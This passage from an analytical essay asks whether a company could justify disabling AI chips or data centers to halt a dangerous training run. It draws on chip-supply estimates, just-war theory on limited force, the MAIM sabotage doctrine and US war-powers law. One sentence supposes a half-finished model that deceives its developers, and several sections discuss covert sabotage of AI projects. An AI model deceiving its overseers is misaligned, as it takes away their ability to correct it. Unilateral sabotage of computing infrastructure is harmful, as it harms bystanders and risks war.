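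Even this limit may not apply when the stakes are high enough. McMahan reports that some theorists who tie just cause to liability still allow, in principle, a war against people who are not liable, if it is the lesser evil. A company could defend standing control on the same ground, which would again require comparing expected deaths. The tests can restrain a company that considers the danger remote or gives great weight to other people's self-government, but they permit standing control by a company that thinks extinction is likely and its own rule would do little harm.

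## How narrow the disabling of hardware is in its effects

In the invented calculation, the site shutdown did as much harm as ten deaths, and standing control did 10,000 times as much. Whether a real shutdown would be that mild depends on who uses the world's AI chips, what they use them for, and how fast factories could replace them.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

AI chips vary greatly in power, so the research group Epoch AI counts them in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million were running, since buyers need time to install new chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year, which would bring the total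 sold to about 52 million by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to its *AI chips*, 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. But the owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent most of it from cloud providers.

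The chips also do far more than train frontier models. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, and that share includes the chips that run finished models for users. The rest serve smaller developers, cloud customers, image and audio generators, biology, robotics and social media recommender systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not establish whether the largest owners devote more of their chips to cloud customers, their own laboratories or their other products. The exact share that serves users is therefore uncertain, but frontier training probably takes much less than half of the total.

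### Who would lose service

Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how a site shutdown could harm people the company wasn't targeting. xAI, now part of SpaceX, developed the site for its own models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of the neighboring Colossus 2. A company that disabled Colossus 1 to stop xAI would now be stopping Anthropic instead. Anthropic's customers might lose service, and SpaceX might lose rent. The deal is worth up to $15 billion a year, or at most about $580 million for two weeks.

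A single site holds a small share of the world's AI computing power. Colossus 1 holds about 1.5 percent of the end-2025 total. The largest known data center in mid-2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5 percent of the same total, and had cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. But the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI found. At that rate, a rule that allowed a company to disable a single site would allow it to disable roughly three times as much computing power each year as the year before.

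The company also can't control who bears the loss. A developer with several sites could continue the training run on chips that had been serving customers, and let the customers wait. Those customers would have trouble going elsewhere because supply is tight. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. In that case the shutdown would harm bystanders without stopping the run. A site shutdown is most likely to be both narrow and effective when the developer has nowhere else to train and the site serves few outsiders.

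A worldwide shutdown would mostly cut off service to people who have nothing to do with frontier training. Chatbots and coding assistants would stop, as would the systems that rank Instagram's feed, select many of the advertisements on Google and Meta, and write the AI summaries in Google's search results. Some of these companies could switch to simpler software that runs on ordinary processors, so the internet would keep working, but hospitals and small businesses that had built their work around AI services might have no fallback. Nearly three quarters of the disabled computing power would be in one country, but people around the world use it.

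A company with standing control could leave every existing chatbot running and refuse permission only for new training runs. Its control might therefore do less visible harm on the first day than a two-week shutdown of one busy site. But it would burden people who wanted to build or buy something the company disapproved of, and it would weaken everyone else's ability to decide what they may build.

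### How long a worldwide shutdown would last

Suppose a company acts once to permanently disable every AI chip, as in Yudkowsky's example of burning all the GPUs, but leaves the factories alone. The length of the halt then depends on how quickly the factories can replace the chips.

Suppose the stock of chips had been doubling every *d* months and stood at *S* just before the shutdown. Without the shutdown, it would have reached *S* × 2ⁿ after *n* doublings, or *n* × *d* months. With the original chips gone, the world has only the chips made since, which number *S* × (2ⁿ − 1) if the factories keep to their growth path. This equals *S* when *n* = 1, so the factories replace the lost stock in *d* months.

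If output stops growing, replacement takes longer. A stock that doubles every *d* months is growing by *S* × ln 2 / *d*, or about 0.69 *S* / *d*, per month when its size is *S*. If the factories stay at that rate, replacing *S* takes about 1.44 *d* months.

The calculation does not account for chips that wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats these as a minor factor, because most of the stock was shipped in the last two years.

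Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Under steady exponential growth, the total stock doubles at the same pace, which puts *d* at about nine months. Li's figure of 2.6-fold yearly growth gives 8.7 months. Older figures give a shorter *d*. The stock tripled during 2025, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate put its growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

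| Growth estimate | *d* | Replacement time if factories keep growing | Replacement time if output is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (additions since 2024) | 9 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 3-fold a year (stock in 2025) | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 11 months |
| 3.3-fold a year (stock since 2022) | 7 months | 7 months | 10 months |

The best current estimates of replacement time are nine months and 13 months. Growth has already slowed since 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. If it slowed further, replacement would take longer. With a *d* of 12 months, it would take between 12 and 17 months.

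After nine months the world would have half the chips it would have had without the shutdown, after 18 months three quarters, and after 27 months seven eighths. So even if every AI chip on Earth were destroyed, the world's computing power would be only modestly lower than otherwise about two years later.

The delay could be much shorter for the developer whose training run prompted the shutdown, because it doesn't need the whole world's stock of chips. At the end of 2025, a *d* of nine months implied an output of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a month. Two weeks of that output would fill a site as large as New Carlisle. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. The new chips would also go into data centers that already had power and cooling. CoreWeave, a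 cloud provider, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks. A developer at the front of the queue for new chips might be training again within two or three months.

AI developers might not get the first replacement chips. Governments could reserve those for hospitals, or for their own military projects, which the company would consider worse. Buyers might also hesitate to spend billions on chips that somebody could disable again. That could prolong the halt considerably, but only if buyers expected the company to repeat the act.

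### From one act to a lasting power

To make the halt last, the company would have to deal with new chips, which it could do by disabling them as they appeared. Suppose it wanted to keep the world's working stock below a tenth of what it was before the halt. At the end of 2025, a tenth was 2 million H100-equivalents, still more than OpenAI had. With *d* at nine months, new production would exceed that limit after about five weeks. The company would have to disable chips ten times in the first nine months and ten more times in the next five, because output would still be growing. By then it would be exercising a continuing power over everyone's chips, even if each use of that power was brief.

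Controlling the factories would avoid the repetition. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the specialized memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for etching chips. Controlling these factories would affect much more than AI, because TSMC also makes chips for smartphones and the memory companies supply phones, cars and game consoles. It would also be harder than this concentration suggests, since Huawei's AI chips, about 6 percent of the world's total in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain in China.

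The third possibility is to let people keep and buy chips but monitor what they do with them. Researchers at MIRI have worked out in detail what this would take. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. It limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations in a run:

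- above 10²⁴ operations, training is prohibited;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition must approve and monitor it;
- below 10²², anyone may train freely.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 times as many.

To enforce these limits, the coalition must know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips by following supply chains, watching electricity use and listening to whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Even finding them all would be difficult. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million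 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

Developers can get better models from the same chips by improving their algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would also prohibit some research and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that a cap on computing power would not by itself pause AI development, even if the cap were below the amounts in common use. A company that wanted its worldwide shutdown to last would therefore end up policing research as well as hardware.

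The draft treaty is less restrictive than a worldwide shutdown in one important respect, because people could keep using existing AI systems. Disabling a chip, by contrast, stops both a hospital's software and a dangerous training run. Many of the treaty's provisions exist to distinguish such uses, which is why it needs inspectors. Reducing the burden of a lasting halt on users therefore requires more surveillance, so a company can't minimize both.

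Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal gives up benefits, could leak sensitive information and makes some kinds of authoritarian abuse possible, though they think the present course is riskier. They want states to accept these drawbacks by agreement. A company that set up the same system on its own would impose them on people who had not agreed to them, and it would lack the police powers and intelligence services the system relies on.

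A single shutdown could have lasting effects without standing control if it convinced governments to regulate or developers to stop. The lasting halt would then rest on other people's decisions, which is much easier to justify in terms of authority. Relying on persuasion is risky, though, because people may not listen to a company that has just disabled their chips.

### How a halt would end

A lasting halt also needs someone to decide when it ends. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has served its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. For AI, he recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organization, founded at the start, would specify when development could safely resume. States could still withdraw in extraordinary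 circumstances.

Finke's reasons apply with more force to a company. He wants the condition for relaxing a limit to track whether the danger has passed, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. He expects developers to try to meet the condition regardless of its purpose, and warns that others may try to keep the limits in place after AI has become safe. A company with standing control over its competitors would have an obvious motive to prolong the limits. Finke also wants the condition to be easy to verify and to leave states enough sovereignty that they have reason to comply. If the company said only that it would release the chips once it was satisfied, it would meet neither requirement, and outsiders could not tell whether it was acting from caution or self-interest.

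The site shutdown avoids this problem only if the company sets its length in advance, for example at two weeks. A shutdown "until the run is safe" could last two weeks or ten years, depending on what the company accepts as proof.

### Whether a short delay is enough

A defender of the smaller acts might reply that the halt was only meant to be temporary. If a dangerous run is days from completion, a two-week delay could give outsiders time to examine it, and a nine-month delay could give a legislature time to act. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that governments can move within such periods once they are convinced.

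This is a good reply when the danger comes from a specific fault in one run. Suppose the half-finished model has begun to deceive its developers, and they haven't noticed. Two weeks might be enough to show them the evidence, and they would have their own reasons to fix the fault. The halt could be temporary because nobody would want to resume the run unchanged.

The reply is much weaker if the danger comes from AI development in general. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country, because they think researchers may need decades to learn how to align superintelligence. Anyone who shares that view can't also say that nine months would be enough. Someone more optimistic about alignment can say so, but would usually have less reason to think the shutdown necessary.

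Competition also limits the delay. A site shutdown generally delays the frontier by the length of the shutdown or by the leader's margin over the next developer, whichever is shorter. If the company stops the leading developer for six months and the next developer is two months behind, the frontier is delayed by only two months. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, but the leading American laboratories are often much closer to one another than that.

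The effect of a delay also depends on what people do during it. Finke points out that if developers expect a fixed limit to expire, they can spend the time preparing to speed up afterwards. The developer's engineers could recover part of the lost time by improving their algorithms while the chips were off. Safety researchers also need AI chips for their experiments, so a worldwide shutdown would take away much of their equipment during the months it was supposed to give them, while a site shutdown would let them keep working.

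The company's hardest decision would come if, at the end of the two weeks, no government had acted and the developer was ready to restart, because every reason for the first shutdown would also support a second. The company could stop there and accept that the act had achieved little, but if it was unwilling to do that, it had never been relying on a short delay.

### Whether a reversible shutdown is different in kind

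Another reply is that switching chips off temporarily is very different from destroying them. It certainly costs far less. About half of the roughly 20 million AI chips sold by late 2025 were Nvidia's, and an H100 cost $34,000 at its 2022 launch. Even at half that price, the Nvidia chips alone would be worth about $170 billion. A reversible shutdown leaves the owners with their property, and the company responsible can undo most of the damage if it finds it was wrong about the danger.

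Restoring the chips doesn't recover the weeks of lost use or undo the harm to a patient whose operation was postponed too long. For long shutdowns, even the property loss is considerable. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. A nine-month shutdown would use up about a fifth of that period.

Reversibility also reduces what the act achieves. When a company destroys chips, the halt lasts until factories replace them. If it only switches them off, it has to keep them off for nine months to get a nine-month delay, and when it switches them back on, the owners have their old chips as well as any made in the meantime.

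While the chips are disabled, the company must decide every day whether to restore them. Their owners depend on that decision, so the company could ask for something in return, such as a change to the training run or a promise not to compete in some market. If it destroyed the chips instead, it would have no further say in what happened to them, and the owners could buy more. Disabling chips therefore does less harm than destroying them but can give the company more power. Some proposals for international agreements deliberately include such a power. Finke describes schemes in which states would hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. In those schemes, however, the states have agreed to the arrangement, and each is as exposed as the others.

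So the difference is real, but it supports only a shutdown in which the chips come back on automatically, on a date that the company has announced and cannot change. That would keep the harm low without giving the company continuing power over the developer. The company would also have to let the run resume on that date, even if it still believed that the run could kill everyone.

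## Whether force short of war needs less authority than war

A two-week shutdown of one data center is more like a single air strike than a war. Philosophers have argued for twenty years about whether states can justify such limited force with weaker reasons than war requires, and some have also asked whether it requires less authority. That debate is the most direct test of the scaling premise, the claim that the authority an act needs grows with its size.

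The debate began with the 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, in which the political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished "measures short of war", such as no-fly zones, pinpoint air strikes and CIA operations, from "actual warfare", such as a ground invasion or a large bombing campaign. International law counts all of these as acts of war, but Walzer thought it common sense that the limited measures are very different, because they lack the "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences" of a full attack. He called the ethics of limited force *jus ad vim*, by analogy with *jus ad bellum*, the traditional rules on when a state may go to war.

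### Wider causes and stricter limits

In 2013, Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun developed Walzer's idea into a set of principles that allow more just causes for limited force than for war. Under these principles, a state may respond with limited force to a terrorist bombing, an attack on an embassy or the kidnapping of its citizens, even if the wrong is too small to justify a war. It may also use limited force against an imminent terrorist attack, or against a government that is about to use weapons of mass destruction on its own people.

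The last-resort requirement is also weaker for force short of war. A state must first try some peaceful measures, such as freezing suspects' assets or working with the local authorities, but fewer than it would have to try before going to war. The threat must still be imminent, and policing must be inadequate.

Other rules become stricter. Brunstetter and Braun give the state less latitude to harm bystanders because a lesser wrong provoked the force. They also reject, for limited force, the supreme emergency exception, under which some theorists let a state break the rules that protect civilians. The state's aim must be narrow. It may use force to end a specific threat, but it can't expect drone strikes to spread democracy.

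Brunstetter and Braun also add a new principle, the *probability of escalation*. If a limited act is likely to lead to war, the state has to justify it under the stricter rules for war, and it must keep reassessing the risk. They therefore reject starting with a little force and adding more until something works. They want limited force to be an alternative to war.

Brunstetter and Braun then consider an exception. If Iran were about to acquire nuclear weapons, and limited force had a good chance of preventing it, perhaps a state should use such force even if failure would mean war. A company that expects human extinction would surely claim the same exception. But Brunstetter and Braun leave open whether a state could rely on it without the United Nations' approval, and whether it covers a threat that is looming rather than imminent. A company acting alone on a forecast would face both questions.

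### Who may authorize limited force

Brunstetter and Braun do not relax the requirement of authority for force short of war, although the scaling premise would lead a reader to expect them to relax it too. They consider letting each state judge for itself, under the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, or asking for broad international support. They favor authorization by the UN Security Council in most cases, but would let states argue for exceptions when the Council's procedure fails.

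Brunstetter and Braun's main reason is that states acting alone often misjudge proportionality, at the expense of the people they use force against. The willingness of many other states to support and join an operation is some evidence that the level of force is right. They accept that a veto could block a just operation, though they cite the scholar Alex Bellamy's view that the UN Security Council has performed remarkably well since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

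They also mention an argument that a smaller use of force would need *more* outside authority than a war. A state under armed attack may defend itself without asking the Council first, but a state that has suffered a wrong too small to trigger that right needs the Council's permission to use force. This argument doesn't apply well to the site shutdown, because Brunstetter and Braun have small provocations in mind, while the company is answering a threat to everyone. The worry about misjudgment applies much better, because a company that would profit from its rival's failure is at least as likely as a state to get proportionality wrong.

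Walzer is more lenient. He thinks states should first try international policing with the local authorities, but if that fails, the state that feels threatened may use lethal force on its own. American government lawyers have likewise argued that a president may order limited military operations without a vote of Congress. Both positions lend some support to the premise that lesser force needs less authority, but only for agents that already hold a public power to use force.

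The scaling premise therefore combines two separate claims, that a smaller use of force needs weaker reasons and that it needs less authority. Brunstetter and Braun accept the first, but they still want someone other than the state to approve the force.

### The drone evidence

Brunstetter and Braun distrust states acting alone largely because of the American drone campaigns. By casualty counts, drones look far better than war. Iraq had 34,500 civilian casualties in 2006 alone, while American drones killed as many as 2,283 people in Pakistan between 2004 and 2011. The New America Foundation, a research organization, studied more than 330 strikes in Pakistan and found that non-militants made up 15 to 16 percent of the casualties over the whole program. The share fell from over 60 percent in 2006 to between 1 and 2 percent in 2012. Brunstetter and Braun warn that good evidence is scarce and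 call the US government's claims of zero civilian casualties plainly false.

Meanwhile, U.S. drone strikes in Pakistan increased sixfold under President Obama. The original policy was to target only high-level leaders, but officials later added "signature strikes" on people whose behavior fit a suspicious pattern. Under Obama, only 13 percent of strikes killed a militant leader, and leaders made up 2 percent of the dead. Drones may have helped the United States avoid larger wars, but Brunstetter and Braun fear that officials stopped asking whether each strike was itself a last resort.

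A company's targets could expand in the same way. It might first shut down a run for which it had strong evidence of danger, and later shut down others because they used a similar amount of computing power. Each shutdown could pass a proportionality test even as the list of possible targets grew. One program can't establish that force always spreads when it is easy to use, but it does suggest that authorization alone doesn't prevent the spread, because Congress had authorized force against al-Qaeda in September 2001 and the target list still widened.

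According to the review essay *But Is It Good Enough?* (2022), the legal historian Samuel Moyn worries that limited force, because it seems humane, is "especially apt to endure in time and spread in space". Obama required near-certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. Moyn thinks this standard helped to cover an expansion of American military activity, as human rights groups concentrated on how the United States fought and stopped asking whether it should be fighting at all. If Moyn is right, people were less likely to question each strike because it was small, and they could be less likely to question a series of brief, clean shutdowns for the same reason.

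### Whether limited force needs rules of its own

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady agrees that states should be more reluctant to launch an invasion than to send in a small armed unit. But he sees no need for a separate, more permissive theory, because states should be reluctant to use political violence on any scale.

Helen Frowe goes further in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016), arguing that the ordinary rules of war, properly understood, already cover force short of war. In Libya in 2011, NATO began with a no-fly zone to protect civilians and ended up pursuing regime change. Brunstetter and Braun thought that traditional theory had trouble with an operation that was permissible at its launch and became wrong later. Frowe replies that the traditional rules apply throughout a conflict, so she would say that a war becomes unjust once it becomes disproportionate. The assessment of proportionality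 already includes the harms of escalation. She also argues that drones satisfy the rule against attacking civilians no better than other weapons, because that rule concerns whom a soldier aims at, and a more precise weapon only reduces accidental harm.

In his rejoinder in *Jus ad Vim*, Brunstetter (2016) attributes the disagreement to a difference in worldview. He starts from practice, where he sees a gray area of uses of force that are neither policing nor war, and for which the moral rules are unsettled. In a reply on the same page, Frowe says that the law may not cover this area but moral principles do, and that none of her objections depended on her own school of just war theory.

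Frowe seems right that the risk of escalation doesn't need a separate principle, since any sensible weighing of harms would include it. A separate principle may still remind officials to consider the risk. But her view gives the company no special permission for small acts, because she and other reductivists drop the authority requirement for acts of every size.

Brunstetter's later book gives a company even less support. It describes limited force as a tool for "areas of contested and fragmented sovereignty", where the police can't deal with a threat and a war would be excessive. Parts of Yemen fit that description, but a data center in Memphis does not, because US police and courts could act there. The book adds a presumption against escalation and a "Rubicon assessment", in which leaders who have already established that force is justifiable decide how much to use. A company that began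 with that assessment would skip the question of whether it may use force.

Koch, in *Is There a Right to Use Military Force*, objects that a right to limited force favors states with advanced technology and may fuel a permanent low-level conflict. Only a state with precise weapons can keep its attacks small. Similarly, a rule that let companies perform small halting acts would in practice empower only those with the technology to perform them cleanly, and those companies are likely to be leaders in the race they want to stop.

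### Sabotage between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies a similar idea to AI. The paper predicts that a superpower would not let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would disrupt the rival's project before that happened, by covert sabotage if possible and by attacks on data centers if necessary. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, the paper advises states to tell one another how their responses would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals verify what happens inside them.

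In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the threat of sabotage as proportionate self-defense. On their view, the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence. They want states to discuss what should trigger sabotage, but their argument does not require a threatened state to get anyone's approval before acting.

MAIM fits poorly with Brunstetter and Braun's principles. A small act of sabotage deters a rival partly because larger attacks may follow, so the doctrine depends on the escalation that Brunstetter and Braun wanted to rule out. If that escalation is likely to lead to war, their escalation principle would require the state to justify even the first act by the rules for war.

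David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, gives a reason to expect sabotage to escalate. Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it, and a delay may not deter a government that hopes for world dominance or fears destruction by a rival. To deter such a government, a state would probably have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which makes uncontrolled escalation much more likely. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects covertly, and both projects continue more slowly.

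Misunderstanding could also start an escalation. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service. In his scenario, the United States mistakes this for a surge toward superintelligence, sabotages the project and provokes retaliation. If each government expects the other to make such mistakes, each has a reason to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

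Mazarr, one of the three, has since proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so there would be no obvious moment to strike. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and to make their societies and data centers more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience.

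Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that clear warnings would reduce the danger. They have a point about MAIM as a policy, since a world with agreed warnings may well be safer than one without them. But a state deciding whether to carry out a particular attack needs to compare the risk of war with and without that attack. Even if the race is dangerous anyway, the attack may still make war more likely.

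Whether states would attack is uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that either side could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. These doubts mostly concern whether a state would strike first. A state whose data center had already been attacked would have a much stronger reason to use force.

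Small attacks may also stop being an option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that AI projects could become very resistant to covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

### How much escalation a small act can bear

In the invented calculation used earlier, a project had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and shutting down the site saved 8 million lives on average but did harm equivalent to ten deaths. That harm did not include the risk of war. The table adds that risk for a data center in a country that might retaliate against the company's home country. It gives the chance of war at which the expected deaths from war would cancel the benefit, and the much lower chance at which the shutdown would break a rule requiring the benefit to be ten times the harm.

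| Deaths if war follows | Chance that cancels the benefit | Chance that breaks the tenfold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 80% | 8% |
| 100 million | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.8% | 0.08% |

Even a one-in-a-hundred chance of triggering a nuclear war would make the shutdown do more harm than good, almost regardless of the direct damage to the data center. An act can therefore have very small immediate effects and still have to meet the standards for war.

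The closest real attacks are little help in estimating that chance. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Just Security's legal analysis, Iran was already in an armed conflict with both states, so the strikes don't show how often an attack on a data center would start a war. They are better evidence of harm to bystanders, since they interrupted services such as banking and payments (Kahn 2026). A state that followed Brunstetter and Braun's strict rule on harm to civilians would have to avoid attacking many commercial data centers, however dangerous the AI project inside.

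### When the agent is a company

Hendrycks and Khoja's defense of sabotage is hard to extend to a company. They think a state may resist a rival's bid for complete power. A company that disabled its rivals' chips and kept developing its own AI would seem to be making such a bid, and by their reasoning states could treat its project as a threat.

The measures meant to keep sabotage from leading to war also depend on governments. A company can't promise that its country will stop after one attack, and it can't negotiate with a foreign power about what would trigger the next. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could reliably identify who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace an attack. But if nobody can, the victim has to guess, and a Chinese government whose data center had failed would probably suspect Washington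 before it suspected a private laboratory. The company could then bring its country into a conflict that no official had chosen.

A company that builds similar systems may understand the warning signs in a training run better than a spy agency would. That is a good reason for a government to consult it before deciding.

Even the best-known proposal to use limited force against a data center left the decision to governments. In *TIME* in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", including one in a country that had not joined. That country would know the rule in advance, and the states enforcing it would have accepted it for themselves, though the country could still object that it had never accepted the treaty.

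If the data center is in the company's own country, a shutdown is very unlikely to start a war, but the company can ask its government to act instead. If it is in a rival country, the company's government may have no power to order a halt and the rival government may refuse to. The company can then more plausibly say that nobody else will stop the run, but a shutdown there is also most likely to start a war.

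## Public-law rules that demand more authority for larger acts

Walzer's view that a threatened state may order a limited strike on its own has a close counterpart in American law. A president needs a vote of Congress to go to war, but presidents' lawyers have long maintained that smaller military operations don't need one. German constitutional law and European human rights law also require more authority for graver acts. The premise that larger acts need more authority therefore has legal support, although in all three systems the body that acts already holds public power.

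### Military operations short of war

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief, but it does not settle who may order a single air strike. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* explains that courts have usually avoided such questions, so the armed forces follow the executive branch's own reading of the law. That reading comes largely from the Office of Legal Counsel, a group of Justice Department lawyers whose advice binds the executive branch.

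Before a president uses force without a vote of Congress, these lawyers ask whether the president could reasonably decide that the operation serves an important national interest, and whether its "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" would make it a war in the constitutional sense. Administrations of both parties have used this test, according to Brookings' *Using military force in Iran*.

The national interest question rules out very little. The Office of Legal Counsel's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018) accepts regional stability, support for the United Nations and the relief of humanitarian disasters as sufficient interests, along with the protection of Americans and allies. The question about size is the main limit. The lawyers treat an operation as a war only if it involves "prolonged and substantial military engagements", which typically put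 American troops at significant risk for a substantial period. They consider whether ground troops will take part, how many people may die, the operation's purpose, its likely length and whether it may escalate.

The operations they have approved differ greatly in size.

| Operation | Force | Reasons for treating it as less than war |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1994 | Up to 20,000 troops | Invitation from the legitimate government; limited risk of serious resistance; no bombardment beforehand |
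| Libya, 2011 | Over 600 missiles and guided munitions | No ground troops and no invasion to follow |
| Syria, 2018 | 105 missiles at three sites | No troops or aircraft sent into Syria; a narrow aim; an attack lasting minutes |
| Venezuela, planned in December 2025 | Over 150 aircraft, with troops on the ground | Possible losses far below those in Vietnam; no plan for a longer fight |

The strikes on Syria most resemble a site shutdown. After the Syrian government killed dozens of people with chemical weapons in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France attacked a research center and two storage sites. The planners chose to strike at four in the morning, when fewer people would be there, and used an existing channel with Russia to avoid hitting its forces. The U.S. defense secretary called the attack "a one-time shot".

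It was also the second such attack. A year earlier the United States had fired 58 missiles at a Syrian airfield, and the chemical attacks had continued. The lawyers assessed the 2018 operation separately from the earlier one, but they did consider what the new strikes might lead to, including retaliation by Syria, Russia or Iran.

The test could therefore be stricter for a small attack on a powerful country than for a large one on a weak country. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* argues that the test would constrain even limited action against a major power. An American president might need a vote of Congress to strike a single Chinese data center. A company that disabled the same site on its own would be claiming more freedom than the president has under this test.

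### From Haiti to Iran

On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed targets in Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* reports that about 75 or 80 people were killed, including 32 members of Cuba's security forces, and that about 200 Americans were on the ground. The Office of Legal Counsel had approved the plan eleven days earlier.

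Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* compares that approval with the office's earlier opinions. In 1994 the lawyers found that sending troops to Haiti was not a war, partly because no bombardment would precede them. In 2011 they found that bombing Libya was not a war, partly because no ground invasion would follow. The Venezuelan plan had both a bombardment and a ground force. The lawyers relied on what the two precedents permitted and set aside the limits that had made each acceptable.

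They also set the casualty threshold very high. They thought even losing the entire strike force would probably not amount to a war in the constitutional sense, and compared that loss with 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution of 1973 largely because of Vietnam, so that war is a strange benchmark for how much a president may do without Congress.

The lawyers found escalation the hardest part of the analysis, because heavy American losses or unrest in Venezuela might draw the United States into a longer conflict. But officials assured them that there was no contingency plan for either event, and the lawyers reasoned that without a plan for a war, the operation would not amount to a war. In 2018 the office had treated careful planning to avoid escalation as a point in the president's favor. Under the new reasoning, officials benefit from not thinking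 ahead. A company could make the same mistake by not planning for the end of its two-week shutdown, and then calling the shutdown temporary because it had not planned another.

The attack on Iran was much larger. On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and more than 40 senior officials. President Trump called the operation "massive and ongoing", and his report to Congress relied only on his constitutional powers. In *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, Anderson (2026) expected the administration to defend the operation mainly by pointing to the limited risk to American troops, which earlier opinions had treated as one factor among several.

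If a country's lawyers measure an operation's size mainly by the danger to their own side, they can call it small even when the country's superior weapons do enormous damage. AI companies could make a similar mistake. Disabling chips remotely might put none of a company's employees at risk, but it would still disrupt a hospital whose booking system ran on those chips.

The War Powers Resolution also requires the president to end hostilities that Congress has not approved, normally within 60 days but within 90 in some circumstances. PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported on May 1 that the president considered the deadline irrelevant because hostilities had "terminated", though he also made clear in his letter that the war might be far from over. CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*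 (2026) reported that he next notified Congress in July, after military action restarted. A time limit does little to restrain someone who can declare an act finished and then begin it again.

### Long practice and self-judgment

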